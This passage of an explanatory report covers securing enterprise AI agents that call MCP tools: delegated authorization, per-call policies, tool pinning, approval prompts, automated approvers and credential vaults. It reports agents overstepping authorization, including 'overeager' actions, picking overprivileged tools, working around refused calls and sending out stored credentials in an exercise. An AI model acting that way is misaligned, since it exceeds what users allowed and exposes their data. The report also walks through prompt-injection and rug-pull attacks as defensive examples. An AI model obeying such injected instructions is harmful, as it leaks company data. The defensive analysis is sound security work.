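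3. She clicks on it. The accounting system finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server sends its code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now act as her.

The MCP server can prevent this by obtaining her consent for each client, by name, before it contacts the accounting system. Metadata documents alone would not be enough if the server accepted them from any domain, because the attacker could publish one.

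They also do not protect a desktop application from a malicious program on the same computer. The program can present the genuine application's ID and intercept the authorization code at the local address where it arrives. Carleton and Parecki concede that this is hard to detect, because the employee sees the correct name on the consent page. Dynamic registration had the same weakness. Fetching documents adds another risk, because an attacker could supply an address inside the company's private network and the authorization server would contact it.

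Dynamic registration is deprecated but will remain available until at least 28 July 2027. The first protocol revision published on or after that date may remove it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features.

### Moving the decision to the identity provider

All these rules make the employee's consent safer, but she still gives it herself. Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces her consent with a decision by the company. AI Beat (2026) reported that it became a stable MCP extension on 18 June 2026. It builds on Cross App Access, a pattern in which an identity provider that two applications already trust for logins also decides whether one may use the other. The pattern entered MCP in November 2025, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

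For the invoice assistant, the flow would be:

1. **Single sign-on.** The employee logs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider, as she does for her other work tools. The client receives an identity token that proves who she is.
2. **Policy check.** The client sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the accounting system. The identity provider checks the company's rules, which may depend on her group, her role and the conditions of her login. If she works in marketing, it can refuse here.
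3. **Signed assertion.** If the rules allow the connection, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). This is a short-lived signed statement that a particular application may seek access to a particular system for a particular employee.
4. **Exchange.** The client presents the ID-JAG to the accounting system's authorization server and proves its own identity. The authorization server checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the client's ID. It also finds the employee's account.
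5. **Access token.** The authorization server issues an access token, and the client uses it to call the MCP server.

The employee sees only the first step. Her ID-JAG might contain the following fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",       ← the identity provider
  "sub": "employee-2741",                       ← the employee
  "aud": "https://auth.accounts.example",       ← the authorization server it is for
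  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",   ← the AI application
  "resource": "https://mcp.accounts.example",   ← the MCP server
  "scope": "invoices.read",                     ← the permission granted
  "jti": "9f31c07a",                            ← a unique ID for this assertion
  "iat": 1796400000,                            ← time of issue
  "exp": 1796400300                             ← expiry, five minutes later
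}
```

The client's ID here is the address of its metadata document. Without such an address, the identity provider must record the ID each application uses with each tool.

An administrator can now replace 4,000 individual consents with eight policies, for example by giving everyone access to the messaging server but only finance access to the accounting server. The identity provider also keeps a central record of its decisions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an administrator can withdraw access immediately through the identity provider, although a token issued earlier may still work afterwards.

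The accounting system's authorization server can still reject the ID-JAG or grant fewer permissions than it contains. Atlassian, which has built this for its own MCP server, treats the company's approval as permission to consider a request and then applies its own policy. Atlassian found that matching people to accounts was one of the harder parts, because identity providers may identify the same employee by email address, internal number or something else. It therefore requires a verified identity claim in the assertion.

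The design also helps with the Monday run, when nobody is there to approve access in a browser. The accounting system's authorization server should not issue a refresh token in this flow, so once the ID-JAG and the access token expire, the client has to return to the identity provider, which can check the company's rules again. The client can do this without the employee if it holds a refresh token from the identity provider. If she has moved to marketing since the previous Monday, the identity provider can refuse.

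### Who supports it, and what happens when somebody doesn't

Okta, which sells identity software, was the first identity provider to support the extension, and C1's documentation describes issuing ID-JAGs too. The launch announcement also listed Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and Visual Studio Code as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as servers. Slack was still working on support.

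Support is still incomplete. Atlassian describes its version as a private beta. Posta, Pathan and Kobler, in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, describe Okta's support as early access and say that the open-source identity provider Keycloak can accept ID-JAGs experimentally but cannot yet issue them. They list support from Atlassian, Canva, Figma and several other launch partners as in progress. Neither source lists an accounting system, so the finance employee would probably still have to give her consent there by hand. The ID-JAG format was still a working draft in May 2026 and may change.

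The client, the identity provider and the tool's authorization server must all support the extension. According to WorkOS, the client and the MCP server must also both have single sign-on with the same identity provider. If the accounting system has no such arrangement with the company, the extension cannot work for that connection.

A gateway can help when only the client lacks support for ID-JAGs. Posta and his colleagues, who work for Okta and the gateway company Solo.io, describe one that carries out the token exchange for such clients. The authorization server must still accept ID-JAGs. Parecki and colleagues recommend the flow only for clients that can store a secret securely. Other clients, which may include programs installed on employees' laptops, should send the employee to the ordinary consent page.

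InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* notes that companies without an identity provider that supports centralised auth will still need a fallback. In practice, the fallback is individual consent, which the identity provider cannot detect. A company partway through the transition may have central control over three servers and 2,500 individual consents for the other five. It also has to block individual consent on the three servers, or employees may still be able to connect personal accounts.

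### Whose identity should the agent use?

Enterprise-Managed Authorization starts from an employee's login, so the assistant acts as her. The advantage is that her permissions limit what it can read. If she cannot open the payroll accounts, neither can the assistant. When a colleague in marketing asks it a question, it can use only what marketing may see.

But the assistant may also inherit permissions the job doesn't need, and its messages may appear under her name. The ID-JAG includes her ID and the application's, so the accounting system can record that the request came through the assistant. All agents in the application share the application's ID, though, so if she runs three, the accounting system cannot tell them apart. The Monday summary also depends on her account, so it stops when she leaves the company, even if her team still needs it.

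Alternatively, the company can give the assistant its own identity. OAuth supports this with client credentials, which let an application log in as itself without a user. The March 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommended this method for jobs such as checking a shop's inventory, where the agent doesn't need to impersonate anyone. MCP now offers it as a separate extension. The company could give the invoice assistant an account that can only read invoices and post messages. The summary would keep running after staff changes, and messages would appear under the assistant's name.

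The drawback is that the assistant has the same access whoever gives it instructions. If the marketing colleague can message it, she may obtain figures that she could not open herself, which is known as the confused deputy problem. To prevent this, the assistant's software would have to check each person's rights before answering. The accounting system's log would show the assistant but not the person who asked.

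A token could also name both the employee and the assistant. The accounting system could then allow only actions permitted to both, and an auditor could see that the assistant had acted for the employee. This is closest to what the NIST researchers asked for, which was to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization, but there is no agreed way to do it yet. The ID-JAG has an optional field for whoever is acting on the employee's behalf, and a client can submit a token for that actor. Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking that token to future extensions. They warn that a client might combine a genuine employee's token with one from an unrelated or less trusted agent, and so obtain an assertion that overstates the agent's authority. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* also lists agent identity and delegation among the matters that the July revision leaves to companies. Tigera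 sells security software, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the draft confirms that the gap exists.

Until there are common rules, which identity the assistant should use depends on the task. When an employee asks a question, her own identity is safer because it limits the answer to what she is allowed to see. A recurring summary for the whole finance team is better run under a separate identity with narrow permissions, as long as only finance staff can instruct the assistant.

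### A decision about connections

Under any of these arrangements, the company decides who may connect and with which scopes, but not what each call may do. InfoQ stresses that Enterprise-Managed Authorization doesn't inspect MCP traffic once the client has its token, and that companies need separate controls for individual actions. Even when the login, policy check and ID-JAG are all in order, a prompt injection can lead the assistant to post the client list with the same token it uses to post the summary.

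## How can a single tool call be narrowed, approved or refused?

To let the assistant post the weekly summary but not the client list, a company has to check each tool call before any software carries it out. It can set limits at five levels:

| Level | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Server | It may use the accounting and messaging servers, and no others |
| Tool | It may call "search_invoices" but not "delete_invoice" |
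| Argument | It may call "post_message" only for the finance channel |
| Data record | It may read only the British subsidiary's invoices |
| Amount or rate | It may run at most 20 searches an hour |

Limits on which servers and tools an agent can use are simple lists, but limits on a call's arguments take more work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that by default they restricted which tools an agent had but did not authorize individual calls. OAuth scopes don't fill this gap. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than one transfer to one person.

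Limits on which records an assistant can access work best when the system that holds the records enforces them. The invoice tool has an optional argument for the subsidiary, and if the model leaves it out, the server may return every subsidiary's invoices. The accounting system can prevent this by giving the assistant's account access to British invoices only.

It is easy to limit the amount of a single call but hard to limit the total for a whole task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays $847 for a flight under a limit of $1,500. That limit would stop one payment of $2,000 but not five of $1,400. A company can add a daily cap, but somebody has to guess the right number. In the 89 sources they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that enforces a total limit based on what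 the task requires.

### A policy for the invoice assistant

This policy lets the assistant read invoices and post in one channel:

```
rule 1:     allow search_invoices
rule 2:     allow post_message  if channel = "finance-team"
otherwise:  refuse
```

Suppose that on its Monday run the assistant reads a payment reference containing an order to post the client list where outside contractors can see it. The model makes three calls:

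```
search_invoices(status = "overdue")
    → allowed by rule 1

post_message(channel = "finance-team", text = "14 invoices are overdue ...")
    → allowed by rule 2

post_message(channel = "contractors", text = "Client list: ...")
    → refused, because no rule allows it
```

The model has followed the injected instruction, but the third call still fails because the check only compares the channel with rule 2. A call to "delete_invoice" would also fail, even though no rule explicitly forbids it. In practice, the rule should identify the channel by its permanent ID, since somebody could rename it.

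Rule 2 has no condition on the text, so an instruction to post the client list in the finance channel would succeed. Conditions on content are hard to write as rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security instructions written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could be enforced by its built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated 16.6%, and human labels suggested the true share was lower. For example, no permission pattern could enforce "Never commit secrets", because the patterns don't inspect content.

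### Where the check can sit

A company can check calls in four main places, and each has different information available:

| Place | What the check can use | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI application | The employee's request, earlier steps and the proposed call | The current state of the records |
| Gateway | The tool, the arguments and the token, for every server behind it | The request, and the text that prompted the call |
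| MCP server | The arguments, the token and details of the tool | The request, and calls to other servers |
| Underlying system | The records and who may read or change them | The person and the task behind the credential |

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decision, while a check close to the data has more power but less information. The application could detect that posting a message is odd when the employee only asked a question, but its check can't stop the message if the agent can reach the messaging service another way. The messaging service can block every route, but it may have no information except that a valid token arrived.

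They therefore recommend several checks. For the invoice assistant, the application could offer only the two tools it needs, the gateway could enforce the channel rule, and the accounting system could restrict which records the assistant can access.

### How a gateway applies the policy

A gateway can pass each call to a policy engine, a program that checks the call against the company's rules and returns a decision. The engine is deterministic if the same call and rules always produce the same decision, which is not guaranteed with a language model.

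Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, sits between the MCP client and its servers. When a server sends its tool definitions, the toolkit scans them for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of other tools. When the model writes a call, the toolkit checks it against rules written in YAML, a common configuration format, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. It then allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. It also inspects the server's response before the model receives it. In Microsoft's own measurements, checking typical rules took less than a millisecond per call.

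To show why instructions to the model are not enough, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against a system whose only protection was written safety instructions. The violation rate was 26.67%. The test did not measure how well the toolkit works. The toolkit judges each call separately, so it doesn't recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. Microsoft plans to add detection of such sequences.

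Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a design from his company, Enclawed, that also checks the server itself. The server's operator publishes a signed document stating the server's identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first call, the AI application checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is on the company's list, and that this signer may vouch for that level of sensitivity. It then allows only the tools on a fixed list. The company could admit Google's Gmail server for searching and drafting but refuse a tool that deletes every message, even if the server offers one. Google doesn't publish such a document, so Enclawed uses its own signed file for Gmail.

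All 48 of Metere's tests passed. The gate refused 31 disguised tool names, such as a permitted name with a second command attached, without sending anything over the network. It accepted two valid server documents and refused twelve invalid ones. Metere then used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks, and the gate refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 distinct forged documents.

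The larger test counts add little evidence beyond the smaller ones. The gate accepts only exact matches, so every wrong name fails for the same reason, and Llama had no key to forge a signature with. The tests show that the code works as its maker intended. They also exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to the server it was for. They do not test what a permitted tool can do, which Metere leaves to other safeguards.

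### Why companies pin tool definitions

An allowlist is reliable only if the tool the assistant calls is still the tool the company approved. A company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep a fixed version of it. But as Anthropic points out, the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. Suppose the accounting server's operator adds a sentence to the description of "search_invoices", telling the model to include bank details in every summary. The tool keeps its name, so rule 1 still allows it. Security researchers call such a malicious change a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

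The company pins a tool's definition by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of its name, description and input schema when it approves the tool. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the gateway recomputes the hash and, if it differs, withholds the tool until somebody has reviewed the change. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking the policy again at the same time, since a new argument may need a new rule.

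*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had made at least one change without changing any identifier. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so these figures leave out the changes that pinning is meant to detect.

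Malicious definitions seem to be rare so far. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, though it could detect only obvious ones. Ordinary updates are the stronger everyday reason for pinning, because they can make a company's earlier review out of date. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Pinning a tool's definition doesn't reveal changes to the code behind it. *ProbeID* (2026) describes detecting some of these changes by repeating test calls and comparing the answers. In a simulated rug pull, the check cut the rate of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it refused only three of seven real changes to servers in a registry, partly because some tools had just one recorded test call.

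### Asking a person

A policy can require someone's approval for a call instead of allowing or refusing it. The approval permits one call, or many if the person clicks "always allow".

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous. Even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe.

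To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Even if they were four times as likely to refuse, they would still approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

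Besides causing fatigue, many approval prompts give people too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt that reads "Allow post_message?" is also uninformative, because the finance employee needs to see the channel, the full text and a warning if the message draws on material from outside the company.

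People do push back on decisions they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans over quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a company should ask for fewer, larger approvals. The finance employee could approve the finished summary once, without having to approve the searches behind it.

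Another way to reduce prompts is to limit what the agent can reach. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed changes inside the project folder and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. The invoice assistant cannot work in such a sandbox because its whole job is calling other systems, but a narrow policy also reduces prompts by letting routine calls through without one.

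### Asking another model

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reconsiders those actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, this approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. Anthropic treats these calls as harmless, so the blocks count as errors. If such errors are independent, a job with 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. Usually the agent tries another approach, so a mistaken block does little harm. The approver also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what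 the user authorised.

That is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that somebody refused or noticed later, so it doesn't measure harm that everyone overlooked. All of it comes from programming at one company, so an approver for accounting would need its own tests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to treat "sort out the overdue accounts" as permission to email every customer.

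In the newer study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users of the two modes may have had different habits and tasks. Outside testers at Apollo Research also attacked the approver, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

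These results, published by Anthropic, which sells auto mode, make a strong case for using it instead of relying on tired users to approve each action. They don't show that it beats careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan since November, except in the configuration that meets US health-privacy rules.

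An automatic approver can judge requests that no rule covers, but it will sometimes be wrong. It should therefore run after the fixed rules, not replace them. If the policy blocks all posts outside the finance channel, the approver cannot allow one, whatever it concludes about consent.

### What narrow permissions cost

Every limit can also block legitimate work. If two customers have similar names, the assistant may need the contacts tool to tell them apart, but the policy above would block that call. The employee then gets an incomplete summary or asks an administrator for wider access.

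An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another way to complete the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to do this. If the company had only banned posts to the contractors' channel, the assistant might have emailed the list instead. A policy that allows only listed actions blocks such workarounds, but it also causes more tasks to fail.

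Someone also has to maintain the policy. A company with eight servers of twenty tools each has 160 tools to consider, even before it considers the arguments passed to them. Language models can write the rules, but not yet reliably. *Reparo* (2026) tested this on 228 software repositories. After automatic repairs, nearly every policy was valid, but a valid policy can still give the wrong person access. The policies agreed with the intended decisions less often as those decisions combined more conditions.

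Many people avoid this work by granting broad access. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need. Individuals also grant broad access. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

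Agents use excess privileges when they have them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overprivileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have sufficed.

### Can software find the least privilege a task needs?

Several research systems try to give an agent only the permissions its current task requires. One of them, *MiniScope* (Zhu et al., 2025), works out which OAuth scopes contain others, then searches for the least permissive set that covers the task. Zhu and colleagues report that it added 1–6% to response times and granted fewer permissions than a method that had a language model choose them.

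Choosing a permission scope requires judgement when more than one would be enough for the task. For example, one scope might cover invoices and contacts, while another covers invoices and bank transactions. Either is enough to summarise invoices, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MiniScope settles it by assigning costs. Somebody at the company still has to decide whether exposing contacts or bank transactions would be worse.

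Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go down to the level of arguments. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A separate program, a solver, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Any expansion needs approval.

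In the invoice job, the first policy might allow posts to any finance channel. Once the assistant has looked up the team's channel, an update narrows the policy to that channel and takes effect immediately. If misleading text in a payment reference then causes the policy-writing model to add the contractors' channel, the solver detects that the change expands the policy, and approval is required.

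Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with prompt injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that only chose which tools to offer did worse on both attacks and legitimate tasks, because it had to allow or block each tool completely. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is vulnerable to prompt injection. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

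For their main results, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from the policies the model wrote, not from the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. With careful human review, the attack rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which should limit fatigue, but a person who approves 97% of prompts is much closer to the careless user than the careful one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version because its automatic updates depended on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver removes that dependence for expansions, provided the approver pays attention.

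*Beyond OAuth* presents PAuth, a system that authorizes the specific operations a task implies, including their arguments. In its developers' tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. These results are promising, but the developers assembled the benchmark themselves, and the results don't establish how PAuth would handle a vague request from a real employee.

Commercial products lag behind this research. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five of them and found that they mostly relied on prompting the user, often with an AI reviewer as the only alternative.

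The invoice assistant hardly needs automatic policies, because it uses the same two tools every Monday and an administrator can write its three-line policy by hand. Automatic policies would help more with an assistant that takes unfamiliar requests all day, because each request needs different permissions that nobody can write in advance.

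## How can an AI system use a credential that the model never sees?

Even under a narrow policy, the invoice assistant has to use its accounting and messaging credentials, but it can do so without holding them. The model names the connection to use, and a separate program adds the credential after the request leaves the agent's environment.

### Why a secret in the context is hard to contain

Suppose the finance employee has an API key for the accounting system, a fixed credential that works for anyone who presents it. She pastes it into the chat so the assistant can fetch her invoices. The key is now in the conversation history, and the assistant's software sends it to the model again with every later request. The software may also save the key in a log or in the notes it keeps between sessions. If the model writes a script to download the invoices, the script probably contains the key,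 and so may the error message if the script fails. Most of these systems are designed to store and retrieve text, so she is unlikely to find every copy.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of five stages. Somebody introduces the secret, software copies it, and a trigger follows, such as a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model. The secret then gives access to whatever its permissions allow, and a long-lived one keeps working for anyone who has a copy. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which has its own vault product, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on the product. If the secret never enters the model's context or the agent's environment, most places that would have kept a copy never receive one.

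Kenney and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found 23.8 million secrets in code that developers published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The count doesn't show how many still worked.

A model that has the key in its context can reveal it if a payment reference contains a request for it, even if the model has been told to keep the key secret. Keeping the key out of the chat but leaving it in a file or an environment variable (a named value that programs on the machine can read) doesn't help much, because an agent that can run commands can read those too. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, Claude sent out locally stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

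Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its own computers. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by the engineer hi120ki, explains that the service used to run code written by Claude in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by making Claude read its own environment. Many companies may still have this weakness. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that credentials pass through the agent itself in most deployments.

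### An invoice search without the credential

With credential isolation, the Monday search for overdue invoices would work like this:

1. The employee approves access to the accounting system. The company's application stores the resulting token in a vault, along with the address of the accounting server it is for.
2. The model writes a call to "search_invoices" on the connector named "accounts", with the status "overdue". The call contains no credential.
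3. A proxy, which is a program that passes on requests, receives the call outside the agent's environment. It finds the token for that connector and checks that the request is going to the address stored with it.
4. The proxy adds the token to the request and forwards it.
5. The accounting server checks the token and returns the invoices. The proxy passes back only this result, which then enters the model's context.

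An injected instruction to reveal the token fails because the model doesn't have it. The check in step 3 is just as important, because without it an attacker could direct the agent to a server they control and read the token from its request.

Agents also run ordinary command-line programs, many of which expect to find a key in an environment variable. For these, the variable can contain a placeholder, a meaningless string that the proxy replaces with the real key on the way out:

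```
The agent's program sends:
    GET https://api.accounts.example/invoices?status=overdue
    Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f31

The accounting system receives:
    GET https://api.accounts.example/invoices?status=overdue
    Authorization: Bearer REAL-KEY
```

If the model prints the variable, it gets "placeholder-7f31", which is useless anywhere else.

### Where each product keeps the real credential

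The main products differ in where they store the real credential and how much of it reaches the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI store it on their own servers. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, stores it on the user's computer, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*.

| Design | Where the real credential is | What the agent's environment holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted vault (Anthropic, OpenAI) | The supplier's servers | Nothing, or a placeholder |
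| Host-side proxy (Docker) | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | A placeholder |
| Sidecar process | A second container beside the agent's | The local address of the proxy |
| Desktop keychain (Claude Cowork) | The computer's keychain | A limited token for one session |
| Token passed to the tool's code (AWS) | AWS's vault, until a call needs it | The token, during the call |

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes vaults that each hold up to 20 credentials for one user. The company using the agent names the vault when it starts a session. When the agent connects to an MCP server, Anthropic finds the credential stored for that server's address and adds it to the connection. For command-line programs, Anthropic uses placeholders in place of the credentials and a list of permitted hosts.

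OpenAI has offered much the same thing since it released its Agents API as a public beta in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). Its vaults accept the same three types of credential as Anthropic's, under the same names. But neither supplier returns a stored secret, so a company that switches between them has to enter every key again and may have to ask its employees to approve access again.

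Both suppliers also let a company run the agent's code on its own machines, but the company may then have to provide part of the protection itself. OpenAI doesn't replace placeholders in self-hosted environments, and Anthropic tells companies to run their own proxy for this. Some hosting providers include one. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox.

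Docker's proxy takes the real credential from the operating system's keychain and adds it only to encrypted requests. When somebody installs an add-on that needs a credential, Docker prompts them to specify which domains may receive it. Two exceptions weaken the isolation. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in an ordinary file that any program with read permission can open. An add-on can also turn off the masking of login tokens, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

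A sidecar is a helper program that runs beside another program, usually in its own container. The agent sends its request to the sidecar without a key, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that OpenAI's hosted containers use a sidecar to control all outgoing traffic. The same sidecar can therefore block unapproved destinations and supply credentials for approved ones.

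Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, while the user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. The virtual machine receives a token that is valid for one session and gives less access than the user's own credentials. An attacker could steal this token, but Anthropic notes that it can be cancelled without affecting the user. This protection doesn't cover MCP servers on the user's computer, because they run outside the virtual machine.

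AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* describes a vault that keeps long-term secrets and refresh tokens away from agents. When a tool needs a credential, AWS's software passes it to the tool's code. Hightower, who writes about AI engineering, stresses that the token goes to the developer's function and never to the model. This is enough when a developer wrote all the code that runs in the function's environment. If the model can write and run code there too, that code may be able to read the token. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret placed in the environment is exposed to code the agent generates, even if the secret came from a secure store.

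MCP tunnels solve the related problem of giving Claude access to a system on the company's private network, such as the accounting system. The company installs a small program that makes an outgoing connection, and Claude's requests travel back through it, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to the internet. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Cloudflare carries the traffic but cannot read it, because a second layer of encryption ends at a proxy inside the company's network.

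The tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP server, so the company still has to supply a token for the server, for example from a vault. But the MCP server often has a second credential for the accounting database behind it, and a tunnel lets that credential stay on the company's network. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtained both the tunnel's own token and one of its private encryption keys could impersonate the company's proxy and read requests. Anthropic's tunnels are a research preview with no promise of continued service. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* works similarly, using a program on the company's network that repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests.

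### Where placeholders stop working

A placeholder works only if the program accepts it as a key and sends it unchanged. Some programs check the key's format when they start and reject a placeholder that doesn't match. Others use the key to compute a signature and send only the signature. Amazon's cloud services, for example, expect a signature computed from the secret, so one computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI suggests keeping such a credential in the company's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation.

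Anthropic's proxy also replaces credentials only in outgoing requests, not in responses. If a program uses a stored secret to request a temporary token, the secret stays protected, but the new token reaches the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic therefore advises companies to request the token themselves and store it in the vault.

A service may also send the secret back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches responses for some of the secrets it has inserted, including in several common encodings, and masks them. Docker cautions that this cannot catch everything, such as a secret that a service splits across two fields.

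If the proxy replaces placeholders anywhere in a request, it could expose the real key in the request's body. For example, an injected instruction might make the assistant post its placeholder for the messaging service in the finance channel. The proxy could then swap in the real key, and everyone in the channel could read it. The destination check would not prevent this, because the message is going to the right service. Anthropic lets companies restrict replacement to the request's headers, where most services expect the key, but by default the proxy also replaces placeholders in the body.

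### The Corvic study

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code inside the agent's sandbox and tried to find or misdirect the credentials the vault supplied. One experiment used a GitHub connector, and the other used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Before running the 16 probes, they wrote down the result they expected from each.

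Five probes tested whether the vault added the credential only to requests for the right host. Ten more covered five other areas, with two probes for each: the program's environment variables, the sandbox's files, leaks to unrelated services, whether running code could see the credential, and access to the cloud provider's own credentials. The last probe checked that an authorised call worked.

All 16 passed. The vault logged in to GitHub, although the code in the sandbox had no key. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. The researchers called three public services that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a login, which shows that the vault had not sent the GitHub key there.

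The FRED connector failed because it was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. The researchers report this as evidence that a vault can hold a key safely and still send it in the wrong form. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment, because without a successful login there is no proof that the vault was supplying a usable key that could have leaked.

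This is decent evidence that the basic mechanism works in one product, but not much evidence about how often it fails. The product's makers chose the probes, and even if the probes had been a random sample of possible attacks, 16 passes out of 16 would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. Kenney and colleagues list redirects, the theft of tokens during renewal and a compromised destination among the attacks they did not try.

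They also rated eight threats before and after the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
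| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
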